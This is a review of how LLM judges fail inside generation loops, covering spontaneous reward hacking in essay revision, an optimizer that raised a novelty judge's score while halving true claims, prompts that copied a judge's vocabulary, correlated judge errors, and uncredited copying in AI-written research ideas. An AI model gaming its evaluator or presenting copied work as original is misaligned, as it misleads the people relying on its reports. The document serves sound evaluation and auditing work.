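In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of a loop adapting to its judge. They started with 23 college application essays written by people. One model, given different prompts for each role, acted as both author and judge, and each essay was revised five times. The judge scored grammar and punctuation, depth, details, style and overall quality from 1 to 10, and the author received the scores and written comments.

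Each role could see either one or three earlier rounds. This gave four settings, and so 92 sequences of drafts for each of two models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Pan and colleagues also hired 23 annotators with backgrounds in the humanities. Three of them graded each draft on the same rubric, and no annotator graded two drafts from the same sequence.

The GPT-3.5 judge and the annotators gave the original essays similar scores. After revision, the judge's scores were much higher than the annotators', and in the last round the annotators' scores fell while the judge's held steady. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. After the first revision, the annotators saw no lasting improvement in depth, which includes how distinctive an essay's ideas are.

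Another GPT-3.5 judge graded the same drafts one at a time, without seeing the revision history, and its scores stayed close to the annotators', so the model could grade these essays reasonably well outside the loop. The scores from the judge inside the loop differed clearly from the annotators' when it and the author saw the same number of earlier rounds, and the gap was wider with three shared rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was not statistically significant, though a smaller gap could have gone undetected with only 23 sequences per setting. The result is still a good reason to show a novelty judge each draft without the conversation that produced it.

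With GPT-4, the judge's scores were also inflated, but less, and the annotators' scores were rising again by the end. That comparison covers only two models, both now obsolete. Pan and colleagues always used the same model for both roles, so their experiment can't show whether a different judge would have prevented the problem.

### Newer models

*Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (Yang and Shi, 2026) reports the closest test on current models. The generators proposed claims about how changes to small neural networks affect accuracy. Each claim could be checked exactly because two published collections of results, NAS-Bench-201 and HPOBench, already contain the accuracy of every network involved.

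Claude Opus 5.5 judged sets of ten claims for novelty and quality on a scale from 2 to 20. An optimizer, also running on Opus, read the scored results and repeatedly revised the generator's prompts and procedure to raise the judge's score. Yang and Shi developed the procedure with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on NAS-Bench-201, then used it unchanged with other generators and on HPOBench. The table compares the optimized procedure with a plain request for ten claims. Sonnet's NAS-Bench-201 sets have no comparable scores from this stage.

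| Benchmark | Generator | True claims, plain request | True claims, optimized | Judge's score, plain request | Judge's score, optimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-201 | Sonnet 5.5 | 79% | 43% | – | – |
| NAS-Bench-201 | Opus 5.5 | 87% | 28% | 8.25 | 8.88 |
| NAS-Bench-201 | GPT-6 Astra | 69% | 26% | 8.04 | 8.63 |
| HPOBench | Sonnet 5.5 | 82% | 43% | 8.12 | 9.17 |
| HPOBench | Opus 5.5 | 90% | 42% | 8.17 | 9.96 |
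| HPOBench | GPT-6 Astra | 89% | 35% | 8.33 | 8.63 |

The judge's scores rose by less than two points, while the share of true claims fell by roughly half or more. The optimized procedure had banned two types of claim "because experts find them obvious", and those were the types most often true. Persuasive writing was not the main cause, since the judge still preferred the optimized sets in four of six comparisons when Yang and Shi removed the explanation attached to each claim.

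The claims may well have been more novel, in the sense that other models also rated many of them unlikely, but they were more often wrong. In the essay experiment, by contrast, readers did not see the improvement that the judge's scores showed. A loop can therefore meet its novelty target by sacrificing something the judge can't check, in this case accuracy. The evidence comes from a single optimized procedure, so it can't show how often this happens.

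The optimizer did find a useful procedure when it was instead scored on the number of true claims that other models had judged unlikely. In one of two runs with this score, it arrived at drafting 30 claims and then keeping 10 in a separate call. With Sonnet on NAS-Bench-201, this raised the share of true claims slightly, from 79% to 83%, and the claims held up more often than a panel of other models had predicted.

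A revision loop can lower quality for reasons unrelated to the judge's preferences. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, Kim (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite convert pictures of tables into web code and revise each result seven times using a judge's error reports. Average similarity to the correct code fell from 0.792 to 0.772 on 476 financial tables but barely changed on 272 tables from other documents.

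Kim then repeated the loop without the judge's comments, giving the generator only its previous output and a general instruction to improve it. On the 99 financial tables that both versions completed, the average loss was the same. Apparently, asking the generator to keep revising was enough to damage good work. A builder who sees quality fall should therefore run some revisions without the judge's feedback before concluding that the generator is adapting to the judge.

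### What the recipe scores can show

In the recipe study by Anderson and colleagues, search raised the loop judge's score by 0.71 points but barely changed the final creativity rating. Two things could have contributed to this gap: the loop selected recipes that the judge had overrated by chance, and the generator adapted to the judge's preferences. The loop sent the generator no written criticism, but it conveyed those preferences by putting high-scoring recipes into later prompts as examples.

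Unless the judge made no random errors, part of that rise must be luck, because the loop kept the highest-scoring recipe from each run. The rest could come from the loop adapting to its judge, or from a real improvement on the contest's rubric, which the final raters did not use. The loop judge also scored the story that came with each recipe, while the final raters saw only the recipe. Having the same judge rescore the kept recipes on the same rubric would have separated luck from the other causes.

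Anderson and colleagues suggest that the smaller judge did better because a larger judge may not be better aligned with the kinds of variety that the final raters reward. But the larger judge was also the same model as the generator, so the comparison changes both the judge's size and whether the generator judges its own output.

The larger judge also served as a final rater, but that can't easily explain the result, because any favouritism towards recipes it had already rated highly would have helped the ones it chose. All the raters were models, though, so the result is a reason to try several judges but not evidence that small ones are better.

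### How much self-preference a separate judge removes

Using a different model as judge removes self-preference, so the benefit depends on how strong that bias is. In *Do LLMs Agree on the Creativity Evaluation of Alternative Uses?* (Al Rabeyah, Góes and colleagues, 2025), four models wrote 300 uses for five everyday objects, such as a fork or a paperclip, and then each model scored and ranked all of them. No model favoured its own ideas, and the models' rankings correlated with each other at 0.77 to 0.87.

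The test was easy, though. Each use was at most five words long, which left little room for a model's typical style. The researchers took the correct order from the prompts, assuming that a prompt asking for highly creative uses produces more creative uses than one asking for common uses. No person rated the ideas. The researchers also averaged the scores in groups of five, which hides errors on single ideas.

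Judges seem to favour text written by models when answers are longer. *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (2026) reports that three automatic scorers preferred machine ideas to human ones. The preference reversed after the researchers controlled for how elaborate the ideas were, so the scorers were probably rewarding detail. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), a model's ratings of human and machine stories differed significantly from people's ratings on all 11 dimensions of creativity, in favour of the machine stories. A different judge model could easily share these preferences.

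Much of what researchers have measured as self-preference may be uncertainty. A judge that picks its own wrong answer might have picked any other wrong answer just as readily. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model. One 7-billion-parameter Qwen model favoured its own inferior answers 37.6% of the time, only 4.9 percentage points more often than it favoured the substitutes. Across four earlier experimental designs, uncertainty explained an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the earlier findings were no longer statistically significant. Most of the models were small or old, and none of the tasks involved judging novelty.

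Judges may also favour models from the same company. In *Re-Search* (2026), each of three judges rated output from its own model family 0.17 to 0.33 points higher than the other two judges did. But one judge rated all output about 1.2 points higher than the others did. Correcting for a judge's general leniency may therefore matter more than correcting for its favouritism.

### Errors that different judges share

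A separate judge is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the loop's judge. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of chatbot answers where the better answer was known. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Judges from different companies shared about as many errors as judges from the same company.

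The effective number of independent judges in a panel of n is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are worth about 1.4. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, got a similar result with nine models from seven families, on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. The nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and even their unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time.

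The correlation ρ also affects how many old ideas a second judge catches among those the loop has accepted. Suppose each judge passes a share f of old ideas. The second judge will then pass a share f + ρ(1 − f) of the old ideas that the loop's judge passed. If f is 20%, the second judge catches 80% of these ideas when the two judges' errors are independent, but only 35% when ρ is 0.56.

Weaker models may make useful second judges because they make errors on different items. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.07 between frontier models and smaller open-weight ones. In the example, a second judge with that correlation would catch 74% of the old ideas if it were as accurate as the first. Smaller models are usually less accurate, so this advantage can disappear. On one dataset, adding open-weight judges to six frontier judges doubled the effective number of judges,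 but the mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than a majority vote of just GPT, Claude and Grok.

These correlations come from other tasks and may not carry over to novelty, though Sinhahajari and colleagues found that judges from two companies both leaned towards machine-written research questions, while both experts leaned the other way. A builder can check for shared errors on ideas that experts have already labelled by counting how many of the loop judge's false passes a second judge also passes. The kitchen's labelling study had only eight false passes, so a useful estimate would need more labels.

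### Using a held-out judge

A held-out judge should be a different model from the generator and the loop's judge, ideally with a different prompt and its own search for related work. The builder chooses it before the run and keeps its scores away from the generator and the stopping rule. If the builder keeps adjusting the loop until the held-out score improves, the loop will start to fit that judge too.

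The two judges may differ in leniency from the start, so the useful measure is how much the gap between them grows. If L is the loop judge's average score, H is the held-out judge's, and t is the round, then

growth in gap = (L_t − H_t) − (L_1 − H_1).

Suppose the builder lets 30 of the kitchen's runs continue to round 10, whether or not they pass earlier, and gets these averages:

| Round | Loop judge | Held-out judge | Growth in gap |
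|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 0 |
| 5 | 6.3 | 6.6 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 2.5 |

Both judges' scores rise up to round 5. After that, the loop judge's score rises by another 1.5 points while the held-out judge's score falls slightly, so the later rounds are probably fitting the loop judge. The held-out judge's scores started higher, which explains why its round 5 score may look too generous.

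A held-out judge can't reveal an error it shares with the loop's judge, or a loss in something neither judge scores. Yang and Shi used GPT-6 Astra as a second judge, and it also rated the optimized claims 0.83 to 1.08 points higher on novelty, but 0.54 to 1.00 points lower on quality. These changes nearly cancelled out, so its total score stayed level or rose slightly. A held-out judge should therefore report novelty and quality separately.

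### Scoring the winner again

To remove the bias from selecting on noisy scores, the builder can have the loop's judge rescore the winning idea in new calls and report only the new score. In the example with ten equal proposals, the winner's first score averages 7.5 and its new score averages 6. If each call has an independent error of one point, averaging four new calls reduces the error to half a point.

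The builder can't use the new scores to choose another winner without inflating the result again. For example, rescoring five equally good finalists and reporting the best new score would inflate it by about 1.2 points. Reusing a stored answer, or getting the same answer from a nearly deterministic judge, removes none of the original inflation.

One new score is also a poor measure of a single idea, though new scores are more reliable for a batch of winners. Hu and Tang found that testing the starting and final instructions on 64 unused items removed the average bias, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 percentage points. When Yang and Shi's judge scored the same sets of claims again, the average gain reappeared, but correlations between the old and new scores of individual sets ranged from −0.22 to 0.62.

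Rescoring ideas with the same judge can't detect that the loop has adapted to it, because a judge that rewards certain words will reward them again. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system for finding software defects in which an automatic prompt change raised the judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system's precision at finding defects did not change. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), every explanation now began with a fixed introduction full of those terms. Rescoring the explanations with the same judge would have shown the same false improvement.

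### Limiting the feedback

It is harder for a generator to adapt to the judge when it has less information about how the judge scores. A revision loop can send back the earlier work that overlaps with the idea and withhold the score, the rubric and any praise. This gives the generator material to avoid without revealing which phrases raise the score. Pan and colleagues' results also support giving the generator and the judge different histories.

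Even with limited feedback, the loop still selects for the judge's preferences if it keeps only passing drafts or, as the recipe loop did, puts them into later prompts. Limiting feedback can also make revision less useful. In Kim's experiment, removing the comments raised the share of revisions that changed nothing from 54% to 84%, without reducing the average loss. A builder still needs a held-out judge or human ratings to tell whether limiting feedback worked.

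### Human checks at set rounds

People can catch errors that all the judge models share. A builder might have experts rate a random sample of passed and failed drafts from rounds 1, 5 and 10, under the same conditions as in the first labelling study. If the experts' ratings stop rising before the judge's do, the loop should stop at the earlier round.

Giving the judge even a small amount of reliable information may help. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a model on evaluators' approval. Accuracy eventually collapsed even with a panel of four evaluators, but giving the evaluator the correct answers to 1% of the problems largely prevented this. Experts' opinions of novelty are less certain than answers to mathematics problems, so expert ratings for 1% of ideas may not be enough in a generation loop.

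Small samples miss uncommon failures. If experts check ten accepted ideas and find them all novel, the 95% interval for the share of accepted ideas that aren't novel still reaches 28%. Experts can also overlook the same obscure paper as the judge. And a check at round 5 can't detect an exploit that first appears at round 7.

If experts find a problem, the builder will probably correct the judge's prompt and will then need to test the corrected judge on new ideas. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a judge whose prompt was tuned on 15 directories of code until its labels matched human labels 80% of the time. With the same prompt, its labels matched 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

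## Checking the accepted ideas and reporting the run

When a loop stops, the builder has a set of ideas that one judge accepted. Some of them may already exist under another name, and some may not work. Checking can take hours or weeks per idea, so most builders have time to check only the accepted ideas and a sample of the rejected ones.

### Searching for an unacknowledged source

Experts rating an idea's novelty may miss a source they would have found by searching for one. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, therefore asked 13 natural language processing researchers to presume plagiarism in 50 AI-written research documents and look for the originals. Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 of the documents with the code from Si and colleagues' 2024 study, on topics the 13 researchers had named as their specialities. The other 14 were published showcase examples from earlier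 work: four proposals from the 2024 study and ten papers from The AI Scientist.

The experts scored each document from 1 (a completely original method) to 5 (a method that matches one or two earlier papers step by step). A 4 meant that much of the method came from two or three earlier works. When a document scored 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi emailed the earlier papers' authors, who confirmed the score for 12 of the 50 documents (24%) and lowered it below 4 for six others. Nobody replied about another six, and including those six with the confirmed documents raises the share to 36%.

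Five of the 12 confirmed cases were among the showcase examples. One proposal from the 2024 study described a "resonance graph" for estimating how certain a language model is. The study's reviewers had not noticed that an earlier paper used the same method. That paper called the graph a weighted adjacency matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of items is connected.

The study included no human-written proposals, so we can't tell from the 24% figure whether models copy more than people do. Experts who expect plagiarism may overreport it, and the authors who replied overturned a third of the accusations. But the experts had limited time, and any source they missed made a document look more original than it was. The generator, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is also long out of date.

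Every document that scored 5 had already passed an automatic check against papers from Semantic Scholar. To find out why such checks fail, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals, then tested how many of these copies two models could detect.

| What the model had to work with | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and the original paper | 88.8% | 89.0% |
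| The proposal and a Semantic Scholar search | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The proposal alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |

Both models usually recognised a copy when they were given the original, so the main difficulty was finding the original. The academic search system OpenScholar and the commercial plagiarism checker Turnitin caught none of the 36 copies that Gupta and Pruthi gave them. Because every test item was a copy, none of these figures measures false alarms.

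Liu and colleagues tested for false alarms by removing the original paper from the reference set and running each check again. The filter from the 2024 study, which had caught all 380 disguised papers, still rejected 359 of them. The AI Scientist's judge rejected 91, and ClaimNov rejected 18. A rejection is therefore much more convincing if the check names a source and changes its verdict when that source is removed. The AI Scientist's judge could name up to three papers per rejection but named the true source for only 292 of the 380 disguised papers.

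Those reference sets held at most 20 papers. When Liu and colleagues enlarged 40 of the sets to about 200 papers each, ClaimNov caught 28 of the most heavily disguised papers, down from 35. Searching the whole literature is harder still. For each accepted idea, a builder can have a model restate the mechanism in several vocabularies, search for each version, and list which parts of the idea match which parts of the closest paper. An expert can then read that list on the assumption that a source exists.

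Mathematics has the same problem, even though a computer can check whether a proof is correct. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes the second batch of First Proof, a project that tests models on unpublished research problems. In several cases, a model solved a problem by adapting a published proof line by line, down to its notation, without citing it. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports screening 700 conjectures listed as open in a database of Paul Erdős's problems. The screening settled 13, but solutions to eight of those were already in the literature. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) reports 126 full solutions from a large run on open questions, along with 140 answers already in the literature and 116 implied by it. The paper calls its claims of novelty provisional because its searches were not exhaustive. A builder should likewise write "no earlier source found" and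 describe the search.

### Carrying the idea out

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had 43 researchers each carry out one idea from the 2024 study. There were 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas. Each researcher got a random idea from within their chosen topics, and nobody knew whether a person or a model had written it. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper, and they could change experimental details but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

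The table compares these reviews with the original reviews of the same ideas, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' on all four measures. The AI ideas also had lower averages after execution, but with only 43 projects, those differences were not statistically significant. This supports the claim that the AI ideas lost their lead, but not that they ended up worse.

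The fall in novelty is harder to interpret than the fall in effectiveness. Carrying out an idea can't change whether someone has already published it, so the change must come from the reviews. The reviewers were mostly different people, they could see results, and they could count work published up to December 2024 as existing. They were also asked whether the idea brought "fresh insights", so disappointing results could lower a novelty score even if the method was new. Human ideas went through the same changes without losing novelty on average, which suggests that the AI ideas had looked more original as proposals than as finished projects. The averages don't show whether reviewers gave lower scores because they found earlier work or because they were unimpressed.

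For individual ideas, the early novelty score had almost no correlation with the later score (−0.02 for AI ideas and −0.08 for human ones). With 24 AI ideas, the 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.4, so a moderate relationship is still possible. Even so, a judge that matches experts' ratings of proposals may be matching opinions that would change once someone carried out the proposed work.

Execution also exposed practical faults. One AI proposal called for a dataset that did not exist, and six called for human evaluations, which the researchers replaced with automatic ones to save time and money. Excluding those six proposals did not change the main result. All the ideas concerned ways of prompting language models, so the gap could differ in other fields.

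At the study's rates of $20 an hour and a $600 bonus, 103 hours of work costs about $2,660, before computing costs. Trying 50 accepted ideas this way would cost over $130,000. Software can now do some of this work. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns ideas for training language models into code and runs the experiments. In one of two test settings, the system successfully ran over 90% of the ideas from two Claude 4.5 models.

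Such a system shows whether an idea works, but not whether it is new. In the other setting, its search raised a small model's accuracy in mathematics from 48.0% to 69.4%. The winning recipe returned to a plainer version of the training method, with carefully tuned settings. The result is useful, but a novelty judge should probably have rejected the idea. An accepted idea that runs well therefore still needs a source search.

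A check on outcomes that takes fewer resources is to compare ideas with papers published later. *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) limited a generator to literature from before a cut-off date, matched its ideas to papers from the next 30 months, and scored the matches by citations and publication venue. These scores correlated at −0.29 with a judge model's novelty ratings, so ideas rated as more novel tended to score slightly lower. Part of this may come from the method, since an original idea that nobody else pursued has no later paper to match. The result is therefore better evidence that the field did not pursue the ideas the judge rated highest than that those ideas were bad.

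### Comparing the accepted set with human ideas

A set of ideas can pass every individual check and still consist mostly of one kind of idea. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, looked for this by comparing 11,683 papers from three machine-learning conferences and *Nature Communications* with ideas from nine models. For each paper, a language-model pipeline extracted the main idea and identified four to eight earlier works behind it. Each of the nine models then generated its own idea from the titles and abstracts of those works.

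GPT-5.4-mini sorted every idea by motivation and method, with seven categories for each. Two of the researchers checked the labels on 150 papers and closely agreed with them, but they had used the same papers to refine the categories.

| Measure | Human ideas | Nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated by connecting separate lines of work | 12.1% | 47.1% to 64.2% |
| Method mainly combines or unifies existing approaches | 5.1% | 22.5% to 38.7% |
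| Evenness across motivations (1 = all equally common) | 0.93 | 0.55 to 0.76 |
| Evenness across methods | 0.92 | 0.72 to 0.88 |

Evenness here is entropy divided by its maximum. Reading ideas one at a time would miss a skew across the whole set. GPT-5.4-mini rated Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas as slightly more specific and less formulaic than the human ones, yet they were still heavily skewed towards connecting and combining. Extended thinking made the skew worse in both models that Chen and colleagues tested it on. In Qwen3-8B, it raised the share of ideas motivated by connection from 49.7% to 71.1%.

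The task may have encouraged some of this, because the models received a handful of papers and an instruction to find gaps across them, which invites answers that combine the papers. The human authors could draw on years of failed attempts and conversations, and their ideas had also passed peer review. The same pattern appeared with other prompts and with summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts, so wording alone is unlikely to be the cause. The models are also older than the current best ones.

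This kind of skew matters in a judge-controlled loop because many novelty checks, such as PaperGym's, readily pass combinations. To see whether the loop makes the skew worse, a builder can sort its first drafts, its accepted ideas and some human ideas on the same problem into the same categories. A simple measure of the distance between two sets is

TVD = ½ Σ |P(c) − Q(c)|, summed over all categories,

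where P(c) and Q(c) are the shares of each set in category c. TVD (total variation distance) is the share of one set that would have to change category to match the other. Suppose that there are only two categories, and that combinations make up 12% of human ideas, 45% of first drafts and 65% of accepted ideas. The first drafts are at a distance of 0.33 from the human ideas and the accepted ideas at 0.53. The generator started with a strong preference for combinations, and revision and selection added to it.

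A narrower set of ideas can contain just as many good ones. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, human product ideas were more varied than GPT-4's, and at least 80% of that gap remained after a model had rephrased all the ideas. But people and GPT-4 produced exactly the same number of ideas that were above the pool's median on both novelty and purchase intent. A narrow set should therefore concern a builder who wants to map a research field more than one who needs a single good product.

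### What to record

Many faults in a run don't show in its final output. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, had a language model check the work of two automated research systems for methodological flaws, such as choosing which experiments to report based on their test results. The model was right 51% of the time, about chance, when it read only the final paper, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

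The record of a generation loop should contain at least the items below. The right-hand column gives example entries for 100 runs of the hospital kitchen's revision loop.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Generator and judge | Exact version names, settings and dates of all calls |
| Prompts | Full text, including the rubric and the feedback sent to the generator |
| Reference set | 640 known measures plus search results, nothing after 30 June 2026 |
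| Threshold | 7 out of 10, fixed on 3 September, before the first run |
| Round limit | 10 |
| Drafts and scores | All 480 drafts, with their scores, the judge's reasons and the documents it read |
| How each run ended | 80 passes, 20 at the round limit, none from errors |

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) requires any study that uses large language models to report model versions and prompts. Versions matter because a provider can change or withdraw a model. According to *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), some commercial services reveal little about which version is running, so the dates of the calls may be the best evidence. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) records both the version and the call dates for every hosted judge. Prompts need to be reported in full because one sentence can reverse a verdict,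 as *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* found.

The cut-off date lets readers distinguish the judge's mistakes from ideas that someone published afterwards. The date on which the builder fixed the threshold shows whether the scores could have influenced it. If the builder tried other thresholds, prompts or judges first, the report should list them with their results. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) asks for this in its list of 45 questions about judge models. That list covers judges in general, so a report on a loop should also include the last three items in the table.

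Builders are more likely to throw away rejected drafts than any other part of a run. Without those drafts, nobody can tell whether an accepted idea was the generator's first attempt or its tenth, or work out how a different threshold would have changed the results.

### Replaying 100 runs

The kitchen's 80 successful runs produced 280 drafts, made up of the 80 accepted ideas and the 200 rejects that came before them. The 20 runs that reached the limit produced another 200 rejects. An auditor can replay these 480 drafts in order under different conditions to see where each run would have ended.

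The auditor can try thresholds of 6 and 8 without new model calls, because the scores are saved. A second judge then rescores every draft with the same prompt and the same retrieved documents. The original judge also rescores every draft, to show how many stopping decisions change by chance.

| Replay | Same ending | Stops earlier | Continues past the saved drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge, threshold 6 | 54 | 46 | 0 |
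| Original judge, threshold 8 | 70 | 0 | 30 |
| Original judge again, threshold 7 | 81 | 10 | 9 |
| Second judge, threshold 7 | 52 | 23 | 25 |

Lowering the threshold to 6 would have ended 46 runs sooner, including 12 that originally accepted no idea. Raising it to 8 would have made 30 runs continue, because their accepted idea had scored exactly 7. The second judge would have ended 48 runs at a different point, compared with 19 when the original judge scored the ideas again. Most of the 48 changes therefore reflect a difference between the judges.

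The audit can't replay drafts that the generator never wrote. Nobody knows whether the 30 runs would have found an idea scoring 8, so the audit can't show which threshold is better. The builder could resume those runs if the same models are still available, but that would be a new experiment. In a listing loop, the more lenient threshold is the one that requires answers beyond those saved. Letting a random fifth of runs continue after their normal stopping point would give a later auditor some of the missing drafts.

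Replaying the recorded ideas with the second judge shows how far the two judges agree on those ideas, but not what the loop would have produced with the second judge in control. That judge would have given different reasons for its rejections, and the generator would have written different drafts in response, so only the first drafts are certain to have been the same.

Two judges can agree that an idea is new and both be wrong, so experts read a random 40 of the 80 accepted ideas and 40 of the 400 rejected drafts. The experts don't know which ideas were accepted, and they assume that each one has an earlier source. They find no earlier source for 14 of the 40 accepted ideas and 2 of the 40 rejected drafts.

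- **Accepted ideas.** The share with no known source is 14/40, or 35%, with a 95% interval of 22% to 50%. That suggests about 28 of the 80.
- **Rejected drafts.** The share is 2/40, or 5%, with an interval of 1% to 17%. That suggests about 20 of the 400, though the true number could be anywhere from 6 to 66.

An auditor who sampled only accepted ideas would have no second estimate and could not tell what the judge turned down. Here the judge seems to have passed 28 of 48 novel drafts (58%) and 52 of 432 old ones (12%). The interval for the rejected drafts is so wide that the 58% could be as low as 30% or above 80%. The interval should probably be wider than the formula suggests, because drafts from the same run resemble each other.

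*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using error rates like these to correct a judge's raw pass rate. In the notation used for revision loops, s is the share of drafts that pass, g the pass rate for novel drafts and f the pass rate for old ones. The estimated share of drafts that are novel is then

p = (s − f) / (g − f).

If the judge passes 35% of the drafts in a later batch, the formula gives (0.35 − 0.12) / (0.58 − 0.12), or 50% novel. But if g is really 30% rather than 58%, the result is over 100%, which is impossible. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrections become unstable when a judge is poor at telling good from bad, and advises reporting the error rates with their intervals. The formula also assumes that those rates haven't changed. If the pass rate rose because the generator had learned what the judge tends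 to pass, the formula would wrongly show an increase in novelty.

The kitchen's data support a claim like this one:

> Of 100 runs, 80 ended with an idea that the judge scored at least 7 out of 10 for novelty against measures known by 30 June 2026. Experts searched for earlier sources of 40 of these ideas and found none for 14 (35%, 95% interval 22% to 50%). When a second judge rescored the saved drafts, 52 of the 100 runs would have ended at the same point.

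The results don't show that the loop found 80 new ideas, or that any of the 14 would reduce food waste. The hospital would have to try the 14 to find out.
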